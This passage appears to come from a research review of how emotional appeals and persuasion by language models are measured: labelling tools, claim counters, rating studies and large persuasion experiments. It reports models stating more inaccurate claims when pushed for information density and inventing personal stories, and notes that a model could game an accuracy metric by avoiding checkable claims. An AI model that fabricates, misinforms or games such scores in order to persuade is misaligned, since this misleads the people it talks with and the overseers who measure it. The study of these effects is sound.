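*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test of eleven models on 46 tasks from earlier research on argumentation. Its main score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision with the share of true cases that a model finds. The paper averaged F1 so that rare labels counted as much as common ones. GPT-4.1 did best overall. Given a few examples of each task, it averaged 0.560 on argument reasoning, which includes spotting fallacies and personal attacks, and 0.597 on finding the parts of an argument.

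Asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step lowered its reasoning score to 0.465. Ajjour and colleagues often traced the errors they examined from this method to trouble with emotional language or failures to follow instructions, which is a concern for anyone using such a model to label emotional appeals. Models did much better when asked only whether an argument attacked a person. GPT-4.1 scored 0.867 on this task without special training, and a much smaller Mistral model scored 0.912 after training on it. A study of one kind of emotional appeal may therefore do better with a single yes-or-no question than with a list of 40 labels.

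The best models of late 2026 are well ahead of GPT-4.1 and would probably score higher, but better models can't remove the disagreement among human labellers. If trained people agree with each other only at a kappa of 0.312, a model can match one of them perfectly and its labels will still often differ from the others'.

Luo and colleagues used no human labels for persuasion and emotion. Four models each labelled every category as present or absent in a text, and a formula combined their labels into a score between 0 and 1, moving it closer to 0.5 when the models disagreed. This is a sensible way to handle disagreement, but it doesn't correct mistakes that all four models share. The system's F1 score of 0.8456 measures how well it separates disinformation from reliable text, which it could do well while mislabelling many of the emotions.

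To test the Persuasion Index, Gong and colleagues gave a human judge pairs of texts, one scoring high on a dimension and one scoring low. Without seeing the scores, the judge picked the text that showed more of that quality. The choice matched the index in 86.2% of 289 pairs, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. It matched in all 20 pairs for sentiment, 17 of 20 for evidence and 13 of 20 for specificity. Most real comparisons are harder because the texts' scores are closer together.

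They also split each of the index's word lists in half and scored the same texts with each half. Across the 30 features, the average scores from the two halves correlated at 0.90, which mostly means that features common under one half-list were common under the other. Across individual texts, the two halves' scores correlated below 0.35 for 28 of the 30 features. The fear and threat feature was one of the two exceptions, at 0.84. The full lists should be more consistent than the halves, but most of the narrower scores are probably too unstable to describe a single message.

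Some researchers ask a model for ratings instead of labels. Hoang, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection*, had models rate pairs of Reddit comments on qualities such as positivity, negativity and truthfulness. They used the ratings, together with a prediction of belief change, to identify which comment had changed the original poster's mind. This method was right 73% to 83% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 57% to 65% when the models chose a comment directly. The models rated truthfulness by how accurate a comment appeared, without looking anything up, so a well-written fabrication could receive a high rating.

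### From a message to a list of checked claims

Claim counters avoid the question of which technique a passage uses. Suppose a model writes the following invented message:

"The county engineer inspected the footbridge in February and found rot in 14 of the 40 supports, which is over the limit. She has never seen worse. The bridge should close."

A tool that extracts and counts claims needs a rule for how finely to divide them. The opening sentence could be one claim about an inspection, or separate claims about who inspected the bridge, when, and what she found. There is no single correct rule, but the tool has to apply the same one to every speaker. If it counted one claim per sentence, a model that wrote short sentences would seem to offer more information than one that put the same facts into a long sentence.

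Next, the tool has to rewrite each claim so that it can be understood without the rest of the message. A fact-checker who saw only "That is over the limit" couldn't check it. A usable version is "Rot in 14 of 40 supports exceeds the share at which county rules require closure." The rewriting can introduce errors. For example, if the tool misinterpreted "the limit" as the bridge's weight limit, it would check a claim that isn't in the message.

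The tool then picks out the checkable claims. It excludes "It should close" because that is a recommendation. "She has never seen worse" is borderline, because someone could ask the engineer, but no document is likely to settle it. Relevance doesn't affect the count, so a true remark about the builder's tax fraud would add one, just as the claim about the rot does.

Finally, the tool may verify the claims against the open web or a fixed set of documents. A web search suits broad political claims, for which good sources are usually online. It works less well for an unpublished report on a footbridge, because the tool may find nothing. A single scale from "inaccurate" to "accurate" has no obvious place for a claim that the tool could neither confirm nor refute.

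With a fixed set of documents, the tool checks whether they support the claim, contradict it or don't mention it. This can detect fabrication, meaning a specific claim that the speaker's available evidence does not contain. A fabricated claim can still be true, for example if a model that never saw the engineer's report correctly guesses that 14 supports were rotten. A web search could rate that guess as accurate, while a check against the documents the model had would find no support for it. A claim can also be supported but false, if the model faithfully repeats an error in its source.

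### Testing the claim counts against fact-checkers

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest use of these methods so far, in persuasion experiments with about 77,000 people in the UK. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 checkable claims from the models' messages. The number of checkable claims in a conversation is its information density. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), with a short justification and links to its sources. For most results, claims rated above 50 counted as accurate.

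To test the tool, Hackenburg and colleagues hired two professional fact-checkers to count the checkable claims in 198 messages and rate the claims' accuracy. The fact-checkers' average counts correlated with the tool's at r = 0.87, and their average accuracy ratings at r = 0.84. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of numbers rose and fell in perfect proportion.

This is stronger validation than most technique labels have, because professional fact-checkers did the same task independently. But a correlation only measures whether two sets of numbers move together, so a tool that found exactly twice as many claims as the fact-checkers in every message would still have a correlation of 1. The correlation is therefore better evidence for comparisons between conversations than for absolute counts, such as "this model made 22 claims".

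The size of a correlation also depends on how varied the sample is. Hackenburg and colleagues chose messages with claim counts spread evenly from 0 to 10, which is a sensible way to test the tool across its range. But the tool found only about 0.7 claims per message across the experiments, so counts for ordinary messages probably vary much less. As a rough illustration, suppose the tool's count differs from the fact-checkers' count by a random error with the same variance for every message. Counts spread evenly from 0 to 10 have a variance of 10, so r = 0.87 implies an error variance of about 3.2. If ordinary counts had a variance of 2.25, the same error would reduce the correlation to √(2.25 / 5.45), or about 0.64. The real drop is probably smaller, because messages with few claims leave less room for error.

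Averaging over thousands of conversations largely cancels out random errors, but not errors that depend on a model's writing style. The tool may be less reliable on models that write differently from GPT-4o. The test could not have revealed this, because all 198 test messages came from one version of GPT-4o, the same family of model that did the counting.

The main accuracy figures excluded conversations with no checkable claims, because there was nothing to rate. A model could therefore raise its accuracy score by replacing doubtful factual claims with appeals that can't be checked, so the accuracy figures are easier to interpret alongside the claim counts.

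### Both tools on the footbridge passages

The four footbridge passages show how the two kinds of tool can differ. A careful labeller would probably choose the labels below from Zeng's list.

| Passage | Likely labels | Checkable claims |
|---|---|---|
| The girl's fall | Negative emotional appeal, evidence-based persuasion | At least 3 |
| "Picture your own child halfway across" | Negative emotional appeal | 0 |
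| The engineer's findings and the county rule | Evidence-based persuasion, logical appeal | 3 |
| "Sound infrastructure policy balances access against risk" | Logical appeal | 0 |

The passage about infrastructure policy states a general principle, applies it, and draws a conclusion with "therefore". It is correctly labelled a "logical appeal" even though it contains nothing to check. A study would group this passage with the engineer's findings if it reported only technique labels, and with the plea to picture your own child if it reported only claim counts.

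The Persuasion Index would rate the passage's reasoning even more highly. For features based on word lists, the score is usually 1 − e^(−0.5r), where r is the number of matching words per 100. The passage has 24 words, so a single "therefore" makes r about 4.2 and gives a structural reasoning score of about 0.88. In a 200-word passage, one "therefore" would score only 0.22. The evidence score would be close to zero in either case, correctly reflecting the lack of facts, but it would no longer do so if the writer added an invented percentage.

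Researchers can find emotional appeals that replace evidence by labelling persuasion techniques and counting checkable claims in the same text, but both results have to refer to the same passage. A long reply might include a bare appeal to fear in one paragraph and five facts about an unrelated matter in another, and the totals for the whole conversation would make the appeal look well supported. Poungpeth and colleagues had their labeller quote the words behind each label, so a researcher could instead count the checkable claims in and around each quotation.

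### How labelling errors distort comparisons

Take again the hypothetical model that makes emotional appeals in 30% of its weak cases and 20% of its strong ones. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of the real appeals, which is its sensitivity. It also wrongly flags 10% of the replies that contain none, which is its false-positive rate. The rate it reports is

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate.

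| | Weak cases | Strong cases |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of emotional appeals | 30% | 20% |
| Real appeals that the classifier catches | 24% | 16% |
| Replies that it flags wrongly | 7% | 8% |
| Observed rate | 31% | 24% |

A true difference of ten percentage points shrinks to seven. The likelihood ratio falls from 1.5 to about 1.3, so an overseer who began with even odds would put the chance of a weak case at 56% rather than 60% after seeing an appeal. Researchers would also need more than twice as many replies to detect the smaller difference as reliably.

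If researchers know the classifier's error rates, they can recover the true rate by subtracting the false-positive rate from the measured rate, then dividing by sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. For weak cases, (31 − 10) / (80 − 10) gives the true 30%. But the correction is only as accurate as the estimated error rates. If a test set contains 15 real emotional appeals and the classifier catches 12, its measured sensitivity is 80%, but its true sensitivity could plausibly be between about 52% and 96%.

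Measured rates are less accurate for rare techniques. The same classifier measures true rates of 3% and 2% as 12.1% and 11.4%. The first true rate is 50% higher than the second, but the measured rates are almost identical. In the group whose true rate is 2%, about 86% of the replies that the classifier flags don't contain the technique.

Classifier errors can hide a real difference, but they can also create a false one if the classifier makes more mistakes in one group than in the other. Suppose the true rate of emotional appeals is 20% in both weak and strong cases, but the model uses more dramatic vocabulary in weak cases, which raises the classifier's false-positive rate there from 10% to 20%. The observed rates are then 32% in weak cases and 24% in strong ones, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the model makes emotional appeals more often when its case is weak.

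To check whether a classifier makes more errors on one group of replies than another, people can label a sample from each group without knowing which group a reply came from, and researchers can then calculate the error rate for each group. Classifiers seem to perform differently on different kinds of text. Poungpeth and colleagues' labeller scored 98.1% for accuracy@3 on model replies, but the best set-up for human-written Reddit comments reached 73.3%. Some of the differences they found between how models and people persuade could therefore come from the labelling.

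## How people rate emotional arguments: convincingness, fallacies and justification

Researchers ask people to rate arguments to learn how emotional appeals affect readers and whether the facts warrant them, which counting the appeals can't show. The main difficulty is that emotional and neutral arguments usually differ in content as well as tone. If readers preferred the story of the girl's fall to the passage about "sound infrastructure policy", it could be because of the engineer's findings rather than the emotion. Recent studies therefore use a language model to make an argument more or less emotional while changing its content as little as possible.

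### Whether added emotion makes an argument more convincing

Chen and Eger (2025), in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, used this method on arguments in English and German. They collected 250 pairs from parliamentary debates, an online debate portal and a set of curated texts. Both arguments in a pair took the same side on the same topic, but only one was emotional. GPT-4o wrote a calmer version of the emotional argument and a more emotional version of the neutral one. Each original pair could then be compared with three altered pairs, which used the calmer version, the more emotional version, or both.

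Raters chose which argument in each pair they found more convincing and which evoked stronger emotions in them, or called a tie. They never compared an argument with its own rewrite, because their opinions about whether emotion *should* count might then have determined their answers. The rewrites seem to have changed the emotion while preserving the content. Crowdworkers scored a sample of 50 rewrites at 4.5 out of 5 for similarity of content, and in all five collections the more emotional versions ranked above the calmer ones for emotion in the raters' comparisons.

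Changing the emotion left the ranking unchanged in 54% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the collection. When the ranking changed, the direction depended on the material. In parliamentary debates, emotion helped an argument more often than it hurt, by an average of eight percentage points. On the debate portal, it helped and hurt about equally often. In the curated German arguments about health, law, finance and politics, it hurt in 30% of comparisons and helped in 14%. Chen and Eger suggest that those topics often require factual evidence.

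The figures for how often emotion helped or hurt are less reliable than the finding that most rankings stayed the same, because of how the study counted changes. The alterations always made the originally emotional argument less emotional relative to its rival. Any reversal therefore counted as emotion helping if the rater had first preferred that argument, and as emotion hurting if the rater had first preferred the neutral one. But people also change their minds for no particular reason. Suppose raters reverse 20% of their rankings at random, and they preferred the emotional argument in 60% of the original pairs and the neutral one in the rest. Emotion would then seem to help in 12% of comparisons and hurt in 8%, even if it had no effect. Having raters judge some unaltered pairs twice would show how common these reversals are.

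Eleven language models made the same comparisons and showed a similar overall pattern, but they predicted people's individual judgements poorly. Their F1 scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.49 on a three-way choice, where guessing would score about 0.33. When the prompt's example answer mentioned a logical fallacy, emotion hurt more often than it helped for GPT-3.5 Turbo and a very small Qwen model. The example may have led these two models to treat emotion as an error.

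### Spotting fallacies behind emotional wording

An emotional rewrite could make an argument's flaws harder to see even if it doesn't make the argument more convincing. Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, tested this with 200 short arguments from teaching materials that contained fallacies, errors of reasoning that can look sound. There were 40 examples of each of five types: generalising from too few cases, attacking a person, appealing to popularity, mistaking a cause, and assuming the conclusion. Four language models wrote 800 emotional versions using loaded words, a personal story or vivid imagery.

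One original argument concludes that ferrets must make wonderful companions because more and more people keep them. In the emotional version, a model added an appeal to imagine the joy of watching them dart around the room. This adds a pleasant image, but the popularity of ferrets is still just as weak a reason for the conclusion.

Three people rated each argument. They named the fallacy or chose "none", picked the emotion they felt most strongly, and scored how convincing the argument was. They saw a fallacy in about 91% of the originals and 86% of the emotional versions. The F1 score for naming the right fallacy fell more, from 0.563 for the originals to an average of about 0.48 for the emotional versions. It was lowest for versions that used personal stories (0.468) or loaded words (0.473), and higher for those that used mental pictures (0.505).

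Longer additions tended to do less harm. Chen and colleagues suggest that an extra sentence usually leaves the original argument intact, whereas loaded words break it up.

The emotional versions were rated only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing, and most ratings in the study were the lowest possible. Measuring only convincingness would have missed almost all of the effect on reasoning.

Some of the drop may come from the rewriting itself. In a preliminary test of eight models, the rewrites preserved the original reasoning in 89% of cases. If a rewrite changes the fallacy, a reader who correctly names the new one is marked wrong. The main study used models and methods chosen partly for how well they preserved reasoning, so this problem is probably smaller there. But a single loaded word can alter a claim. For example, one original argument called people who "don't like" K-pop racist,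 and the rewrite changed "don't like" to "hate".

The results also varied with the emotion that raters said they felt:

| Strongest emotion felt | F1 for naming the fallacy | Convincingness |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 0.528 | About 0.3 standard deviations above average |
| Anger | 0.501 | Near average |
| Surprise | 0.464 | Near average |
| Disgust | 0.461 | Slightly below average |
| None | 0.437 | Near average |
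| Sadness | 0.337 | About 0.3 standard deviations above average |
| Fear | 0.283 | About 0.3 standard deviations above average |

Raters who felt fear were significantly worse at detecting fallacies than those who felt no emotion, and the result for sadness was borderline. Raters who felt enjoyment detected fallacies better and also found the arguments more convincing, so an emotion that makes people more receptive doesn't necessarily make them less careful.

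However, the researchers did not control which emotions the raters felt. Poor reasoning could have caused the fear, since a person who misses the flaw in a frightening argument has more reason to be frightened by it. Fear was also the emotion raters chose least often, which makes its score less certain. The comparison between original and emotional versions is stronger evidence, because the researchers controlled the wording.

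All 200 original arguments were fallacious, so the study can't show whether emotional wording also makes people see flaws in sound arguments. That is the mistake an overseer who distrusts emotion is most likely to make.

### When the facts warrant an emotion

Neither study asked raters whether the emotion was warranted. Chen and colleagues remark that fear is justified if the house is burning, but many textbooks and fallacy lists make little allowance for such cases. *Appeal to the Angry Emotions* (Brinton, 1988) traces logicians' suspicion of emotional appeals back at least to Antoine Arnauld's *The Art of Thinking* (1662). In 1986, Irving Copi's *Introduction to Logic* still listed the appeal to pity as a fallacy, but only when the conclusion concerned a question of fact rather than sentiment. Konat and Santibáñez (2026) associate this suspicion with formal logic and with positivism, which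 took science as the model of rational thought.

There is a serious argument for treating emotional appeals as fallacies. Pity for a defendant doesn't show that the defendant is innocent, and fear of a collapse doesn't show that a bridge's supports are rotten. Manolescu (2006), in *A Normative Pragmatic Perspective on Appealing to Emotions in Argumentation*, cites the logician Trudy Govier for the view that emotional appeals are not good reasons for belief or action. She also describes pragma-dialectics, a school that judges arguments by the rules of an ideal discussion. One rule is that people may defend a position only with argumentation, and it is unclear whether any emotional appeal could meet that standard. The Stoic philosopher Seneca held that anger is never legitimate. If he was right, no appeal to anger could be justified, whatever the facts.

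Brinton sides with Aristotle, who thought that people who don't get angry at the right things are fools. On this view, a speaker can argue *for* an emotion by giving the audience reasons to feel it. Brinton proposes testing such an argument by asking whether the stated facts, if true, would justify the emotion, and whether the emotion's intensity fits them. As with any argument, someone must also check whether the facts are true.

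Brinton discusses a speech that Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, gave in England in 1846. Douglass wanted condemnation to "blaze down" on American slaveholders from every direction. Almost the whole speech describes what slaveholders did, and Douglass documented some of these claims and could have documented others. Brinton also discusses Cleon, who urged the Athenians to kill every man in the rebellious city of Mytilene. Cleon described a calculated betrayal by a city that Athens had treated well, which might justify some anger. Brinton asks separately whether it justifies as much anger as Cleon wanted, and whether killing the men would be an appropriate response.

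Walton (1992), in *The Place of Emotion in Argument*, also rejected dismissing emotional appeals outright, and judged each one by the type of conversation it belongs to. For instance, a threat may be normal in a negotiation, and a rousing appeal is normal in a campaign speech. According to Deigh's 1995 review of the book, Walton considered an appeal fallacious when it worked against the purpose of the conversation. In his later textbook, *Informal Logic* (2008), Walton warned that an emotional appeal can build a personal bond that leads people to trust the speaker and stop asking critical questions. This fits the view Chen and Eger attribute to Macagno and Walton (2010), that emotive language can reasonably support an argument about values if it remains open to critical questioning.

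Deigh agrees that many emotional appeals are legitimate but rejects Walton's definition of a fallacy. A circular argument might win over a stubborn negotiator and help both sides reach the agreement they wanted, yet it would still be circular.

Deigh prefers to distinguish inflated emotion from misplaced emotion. A defence lawyer who exaggerates a client's illness to keep the client out of prison inflates the judge's sympathy, though the illness is still relevant because prison is harder on sick people. A lawyer who dwells on the hard lives of the client's ancestors arouses misplaced sympathy, because those lives have no bearing on the sentence. Fact-checking would catch the exaggeration but not the irrelevant appeal.

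Neutral wording can mislead too. Deigh argues that a description of truly alarming circumstances has to convey alarm, because a flat description would give a false idea of how bad they are. If so, removing the emotion from every answer would make some answers less accurate.

Manolescu asks whether an emotional appeal fits the rest of the argument and the occasion. Her main example is Douglass's 1852 speech about the Fourth of July to an anti-slavery audience in Rochester, New York. The listeners already believed slavery was wrong, and Douglass told them that proving it by logic would insult their understanding. They expected some emotion at a ceremonial event, and Douglass had warned them that his language would be severe. Manolescu finds his intense indignation reasonable in that setting.

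The same standard can count against an appeal. Manolescu asks what readers could have concluded if an 1833 anti-slavery declaration had appealed only to patriotism. Its writers had plenty of reasons to give and enough space to give them, so leaving them out would have been a "fallible sign" of a weak case or poor preparation. This resembles the inference in disclosure games.

Judging by fit has a weakness, because an audience may expect emotion that the facts don't support. If a town meeting were already in a panic about the footbridge, a panicked speech would fit the occasion whatever the engineer had found. Brinton's tests are harder to satisfy this way because they compare the emotion with its grounds.

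### Rating an appeal against its context

In *Justification of Emotional Appeal in Computational Argumentation*, Chen and Eger turned ideas like these into a rating task. They assembled 1,176 arguments, each paired with a context that gives background information for judging the appeal. The material came from 2025 UK parliamentary debates about wars and migration, and from claims and evidence on Wikipedia. In half of the pairs, a language model had added emotion to a neutral argument. In half, a model had altered the context, for example by making a harm less likely or its source less reliable.

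The raters, 295 people in the UK and US, scored each pair on four criteria and then gave an overall score for how justified the appeal was. The table shows how the criteria apply to one argument in two contexts. The argument is that animal research must stop because laboratory animals suffer "agonizing pain, suffering and death". Raters read it as an appeal to pity of the highest strength. In the first context, the animals suffer mild discomfort and a temporary loss of appetite. In the second, researchers testing lethal doses pump a product into animals' stomachs until the animals die, which can take days or weeks.

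| Criterion | Question for the rater | Scale | Mild discomfort | Lethal-dose test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical support | Does the context support the argument? | −3 to 3 | −3 | 3 |
| Emotion fit | Does this type of emotion fit the situation? | 1 to 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Evidential proportionality | Does the strength of the emotion match the severity that the context shows? | 1 to 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Normative acceptability | Do social and cultural norms allow this appeal here? | 1 to 5 | 1 | 5 |
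| Overall justification | How justified is the appeal? | 1 to 5 | 1 | 5 |

Mild discomfort contradicts the claim of agonising pain, so logical support is as low as it can be. Proportionality is also low, and the raters said this was because the harm was exaggerated. More surprisingly, they gave emotion fit the lowest score. Even mild discomfort is a reason for some pity, so a strict reading of the definitions might find that the emotion is right but far too strong.

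Ratings on the criteria were also correlated in the rest of the data. The pairwise correlations ranged from 0.52 to 0.73, and one underlying dimension accounted for about 72% of the variation. People seem to form a general impression of whether an appeal is justified, which then influences every answer they give.

### What goes with a high rating

Chen and Eger used regression to estimate how much the overall score rises with each criterion when the other three are held constant. Normative acceptability had the largest coefficient, at 0.399, followed by evidential proportionality at 0.301, emotion fit at 0.165 and logical support at 0.097. The order varied by emotion. Acceptability mattered most for anger (0.602), but for guilt proportionality mattered most (0.502) and acceptability had no detectable effect, perhaps because a speaker who blames people needs evidence that they are responsible.

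The regression is weak evidence that people hardly care about logic. The guidelines told raters to base the overall score on emotion fit, proportionality and acceptability, and did not include logical support in that list. Most of the contexts also supported their arguments, as Chen and Eger point out, so logical support varied little in the regression data.

In contexts that opposed the argument or were neutral towards it, emotional appeals still averaged between 2.42 and 2.72 out of 5. Chen and Eger take this to complicate the theory that an emotional appeal is justified only if the premises justify the conclusion. But the guidelines may have influenced this result too, because they suggested a score of "often 2-3" for a socially acceptable emotion in a context that strongly contradicts the argument.

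The finding about strength does not have this problem. Chen and Eger compared 893 pairs of arguments that shared a context but differed in the strength of their appeals. The stronger appeal scored lower on justification in only 20.7% of pairs, and the same or higher in the rest. Readers therefore don't seem to treat intensity as a fault in itself, and a penalty based on intensity alone would fall on many appeals they consider justified. Much of the collection concerned wars and refugees, and the result might differ for trivial situations, where strong emotion is seldom proportionate.

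Two arguments about aid to Gaza illustrate the finding and its limits. The only context given for both was that a peace plan would let in at least 600 trucks a day to meet the basic needs of more than two million people. A call to do whatever it takes to "stop people dying of starvation" scored 5 for strength and 5 for justification. An argument that described mothers watching their children waste away scored 4 for strength but only 2 for justification, and raters expressed doubts about probability and the reliability of the information. The context mentioned neither starvation nor children. Raters were told to ignore outside knowledge, but the context alone seems unlikely to explain such different scores.

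### How far the raters and models agreed

Some of that inconsistency is ordinary disagreement between raters. Five people rated each pair, but Chen and Eger kept only the three in each group who agreed best with the others on overall justification. For that score, the average weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement, was 0.326. It was lower for all four criteria. All three raters gave the same overall score in only 13.4% of cases. Agreement among all five would presumably have been lower.

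Two language models, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, predicted the ratings using prompts that an automatic procedure had repeatedly revised. Their predictions of overall justification correlated with the human labels at 0.312 and 0.350. On normative acceptability, the criterion with the most weight, GPT-5.4-mini's correlation was only 0.135. Stronger models might do better, but part of the difficulty lies in the labels, since the remaining human raters correlated with each other at only 0.390 on overall justification. An overseer could not rely on these labels to train a model to pass justified appeals and flag the rest.

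### When the context is false

Even perfect agreement would show only what these raters considered justified. All of them were native English speakers with higher education, and other groups may have different norms about public anger or shame.

The task also does not assess whether the context is true or complete, as Chen and Eger acknowledge. Suppose a model invents a report of rot in 14 of the footbridge's 40 supports and follows it with a strong appeal to fear. A rater who receives the report as context should find that fear fits the situation and that its strength matches the danger, so the appeal would score well because of the fabrication. A true but selective context could have the same effect, for example if it left out that the county had replaced the rotten supports last week.

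Raters take sources into account. Of the specific reasons they could give for lowering a proportionality score, doubt about the reliability of the information was associated with the lowest scores, which averaged 2.69 out of 5. But a fabricated report would probably name the county engineer, the kind of source that removes such doubt.

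## Randomised experiments: facts against stories and moral appeals

A person can rate an argument highly without changing their mind. To find out what changes beliefs, researchers randomly assign people to talk with a model that uses one of several persuasion strategies, then compare the groups' beliefs. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so if their beliefs differ by more than chance would explain, the conversations must be the cause.

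Hackenburg and colleagues, whose claim counts appeared above, ran the largest experiments of this kind and published them in *Science* in December 2025. UK adults talked with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of one of 707 political positions, such as lifting the two-child cap on benefits or letting police use live facial recognition in public. The paper reports 76,977 participants across three studies, but some people took part in more than one, so the number of individuals was 42,357.

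Participants first rated the position on a scale from 0 to 100 and wrote down their reasons. They then exchanged messages with the model for two to ten turns and rated the position again. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. A control group talked with a model about something non-political, such as cats or office work. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, in points.

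### Eight ways to persuade

In each conversation, the model received one of eight instructions at random. The table gives each strategy's effect compared with the basic prompt, averaged across the studies. The last column shows the lowest and highest average claim counts from four sets of conversations, two in Study 1 and one in each later study.

| Strategy | What the model was to do | Effect against the basic prompt | Checkable claims per conversation |
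|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Present new facts, data, research and expert opinion | +2.29 | 8.0 to 21.8 |
| Mixed ("mega") | Switch freely between the other strategies | +1.37 | 3.4 to 12.4 |
| Debate | Combine many kinds of argument and rebut objections | +1.26 | 3.9 to 12.8 |
| Norms | Show that other people, especially similar ones, agree | +0.04 | 3.3 to 12.0 |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | 0 | 1.6 to 4.3 |
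| Storytelling | Tell sympathetic personal stories | −0.02 | 2.2 to 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | Connect the position to the user's own moral values | −0.78 | 1.0 to 2.2 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the user's views before offering arguments | −1.53 | 0.9 to 2.5 |

Compared with the control group, the information prompt moved people by 10.60 points and the basic prompt by 8.34, so the information prompt was 27% more persuasive. In the first set of conversations, which used only ten issues and included many small models, the debate prompt came out ahead. It gained 1.97 points over the basic prompt, while the information prompt gained 1.41, but a gap that small between the debate and information prompts could be chance.

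Storytelling, moral reframing and deep canvassing are the closest of the eight to emotional appeals. The storytelling prompt called for "specific, emotional details", the moral prompt instructed the model to listen for values such as care and loyalty, and the deep canvassing prompt instructed it to validate the user's emotions. Storytelling did about as well as the basic prompt. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse, though even deep canvassing shifted opinions by roughly seven points.

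### What the experiment did not compare

None of the eight prompts called for a purely emotional appeal. The storytelling prompt instructed the model to weave relevant facts into its stories, and the model made slightly more checkable claims with it than with the basic prompt in all four sets of conversations. In the footbridge example, this kind of storytelling is closer to the passage about the girl's fall than to "Picture your own child halfway across." The information prompt instructed the model to build a logical case "rather than using emotional appeals". The experiment therefore can't show how persuasive a bare appeal to fear would have been, or whether the information prompt would have been even more persuasive with some emotion added.

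The three softer strategies may also work better when people use them than when models do. The storytelling prompt instructed the model to tell a story about someone it had recently spoken to online. The model presumably had to invent this person, and participants had read a consent form saying that they might be talking to an AI. Deep canvassing opens with several turns of questions, but participants could leave after two turns, so some may have left before the model made its case. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that people may see AI as less empathic, and they stress that their results do not show these strategies to be weaker in general.

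GPT-4o graded 1,000 conversations for the presence of each strategy, as a check that the models followed their instructions. Under every prompt, the strategy the model was told to use scored highest. No human raters checked these grades.

### Whether the number of claims explains the effect

The strategies with the most checkable claims also tended to persuade best. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that each extra claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). In a separate analysis of all their experimental conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion. They conclude that information density is a key driver of AI persuasion.

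The correlation behind this conclusion is uncertain. It is 0.77 in the accepted version of the paper, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99, and 0.76 in the July 2025 preprint, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99. These intervals are consistent with almost no relationship or a nearly perfect one, and they are this wide mainly because only eight prompts were compared. The interval around the slope is much narrower, but the slope model seems to treat the 32 averages (eight prompts in four sets of conversations) as if they came from 32 different prompts. If so, the slope is more uncertain than its interval indicates.

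A bigger problem is that the researchers randomised the prompts but not the number of claims. The information prompt caused models to make more claims and people to change their minds more, but this doesn't show that the extra claims persuaded people. The prompt also told models to cite specific studies, answer common misconceptions, use analogies and present everything "clearly and authoritatively", and any of these might have helped.

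If the number of claims alone explained the gain, the gain should be larger in comparisons with more extra claims. For five comparisons, the next table shows the number of extra claims multiplied by 0.30 beside the observed difference.

| Comparison | Extra claims | Predicted gain | Observed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information against basic prompt, Study 1, second set | 6.4 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Information against basic prompt, Study 3 | 17.5 | 5.2 | 2.8 |
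| Norms against basic prompt, Study 3 | 7.6 | 2.3 | −0.9 |
| With against without a reward model, Study 2, open models | 1.2 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Grok-3 against GPT-4.5, both with the information prompt, Study 3 | 13.0 | 3.9 | −3.7 |

The prediction is reasonable for the first comparison but poor for the rest. In Study 3, the norms prompt nearly tripled the number of claims but was slightly less persuasive than the basic prompt. It instructed models to give statistics about local support and endorsements from respected figures. These statements can be checked, but they are weak evidence that a policy is a good idea. The debate prompt produced about the same number of claims and did two points better. The relevance of claims probably matters too, and counting them does not measure it.

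The reward model was a version of GPT-4o that Hackenburg and colleagues trained to predict belief change. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This added only about one claim per conversation but raised persuasion by 2.3 points, so the reward model must have been selecting mostly for something other than the number of claims. The paper does not identify what that was. It could have been better reasons, a warmer tone or more emotion.

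Because an automatic claim counter might be affected by writing style, Hackenburg and colleagues also asked participants how far they agreed with "I feel like I learned a lot". Across the eight prompts, the answers correlated with persuasion at 0.90, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.00. This tighter result fits the view that people respond to information. But people who have just changed their minds have a reason to say they learned something, so the persuasion may partly explain the answers.

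A reply full of facts could also work as a peripheral cue, because a model that cites four studies seems expert even to a reader who doesn't weigh its claims. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect was still present a month later, which weakly suggests that people did weigh the claims, since we would expect the effects of careful thought to last. But the follow-up covered GPT-4o's conversations as a whole, so it doesn't show that the effects of fact-heavy conversations lasted longer than those of stories.

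An experiment could separate these explanations by varying the claims while keeping the tone and length the same. For example, some participants could receive ten relevant facts, others ten true but irrelevant facts, and others two relevant facts in equally authoritative language. If the irrelevant facts persuaded as well as the relevant ones, people would be responding to the appearance of evidence.

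### More claims, fewer of them accurate

Across all the studies, the fact-checking tool rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. The share fell when models had to supply a lot of information, as these figures from Study 3 show.

| Model | Prompt | Claims per conversation | Share accurate | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | Other | 2.9 | 90% | 8.5 |
| | Information | 10.9 | 84% | 10.4 |
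| GPT-4.5 | Other | 8.3 | 82% | 10.5 |
| | Information | 22.3 | 72% | 15.5 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | Other | 9.4 | 78% | 11.8 |
| | Information | 27.8 | 62% | 15.4 |
| Grok-3 | Other | 13.0 | 73% | 9.0 |
| | Information | 35.3 | 45% | 11.8 |

For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the information prompt raised persuasion by about 3.5 points and lowered the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. The number of accurate claims per conversation rose from roughly seven to 17, while the number of false or doubtful ones rose from roughly two to 11.

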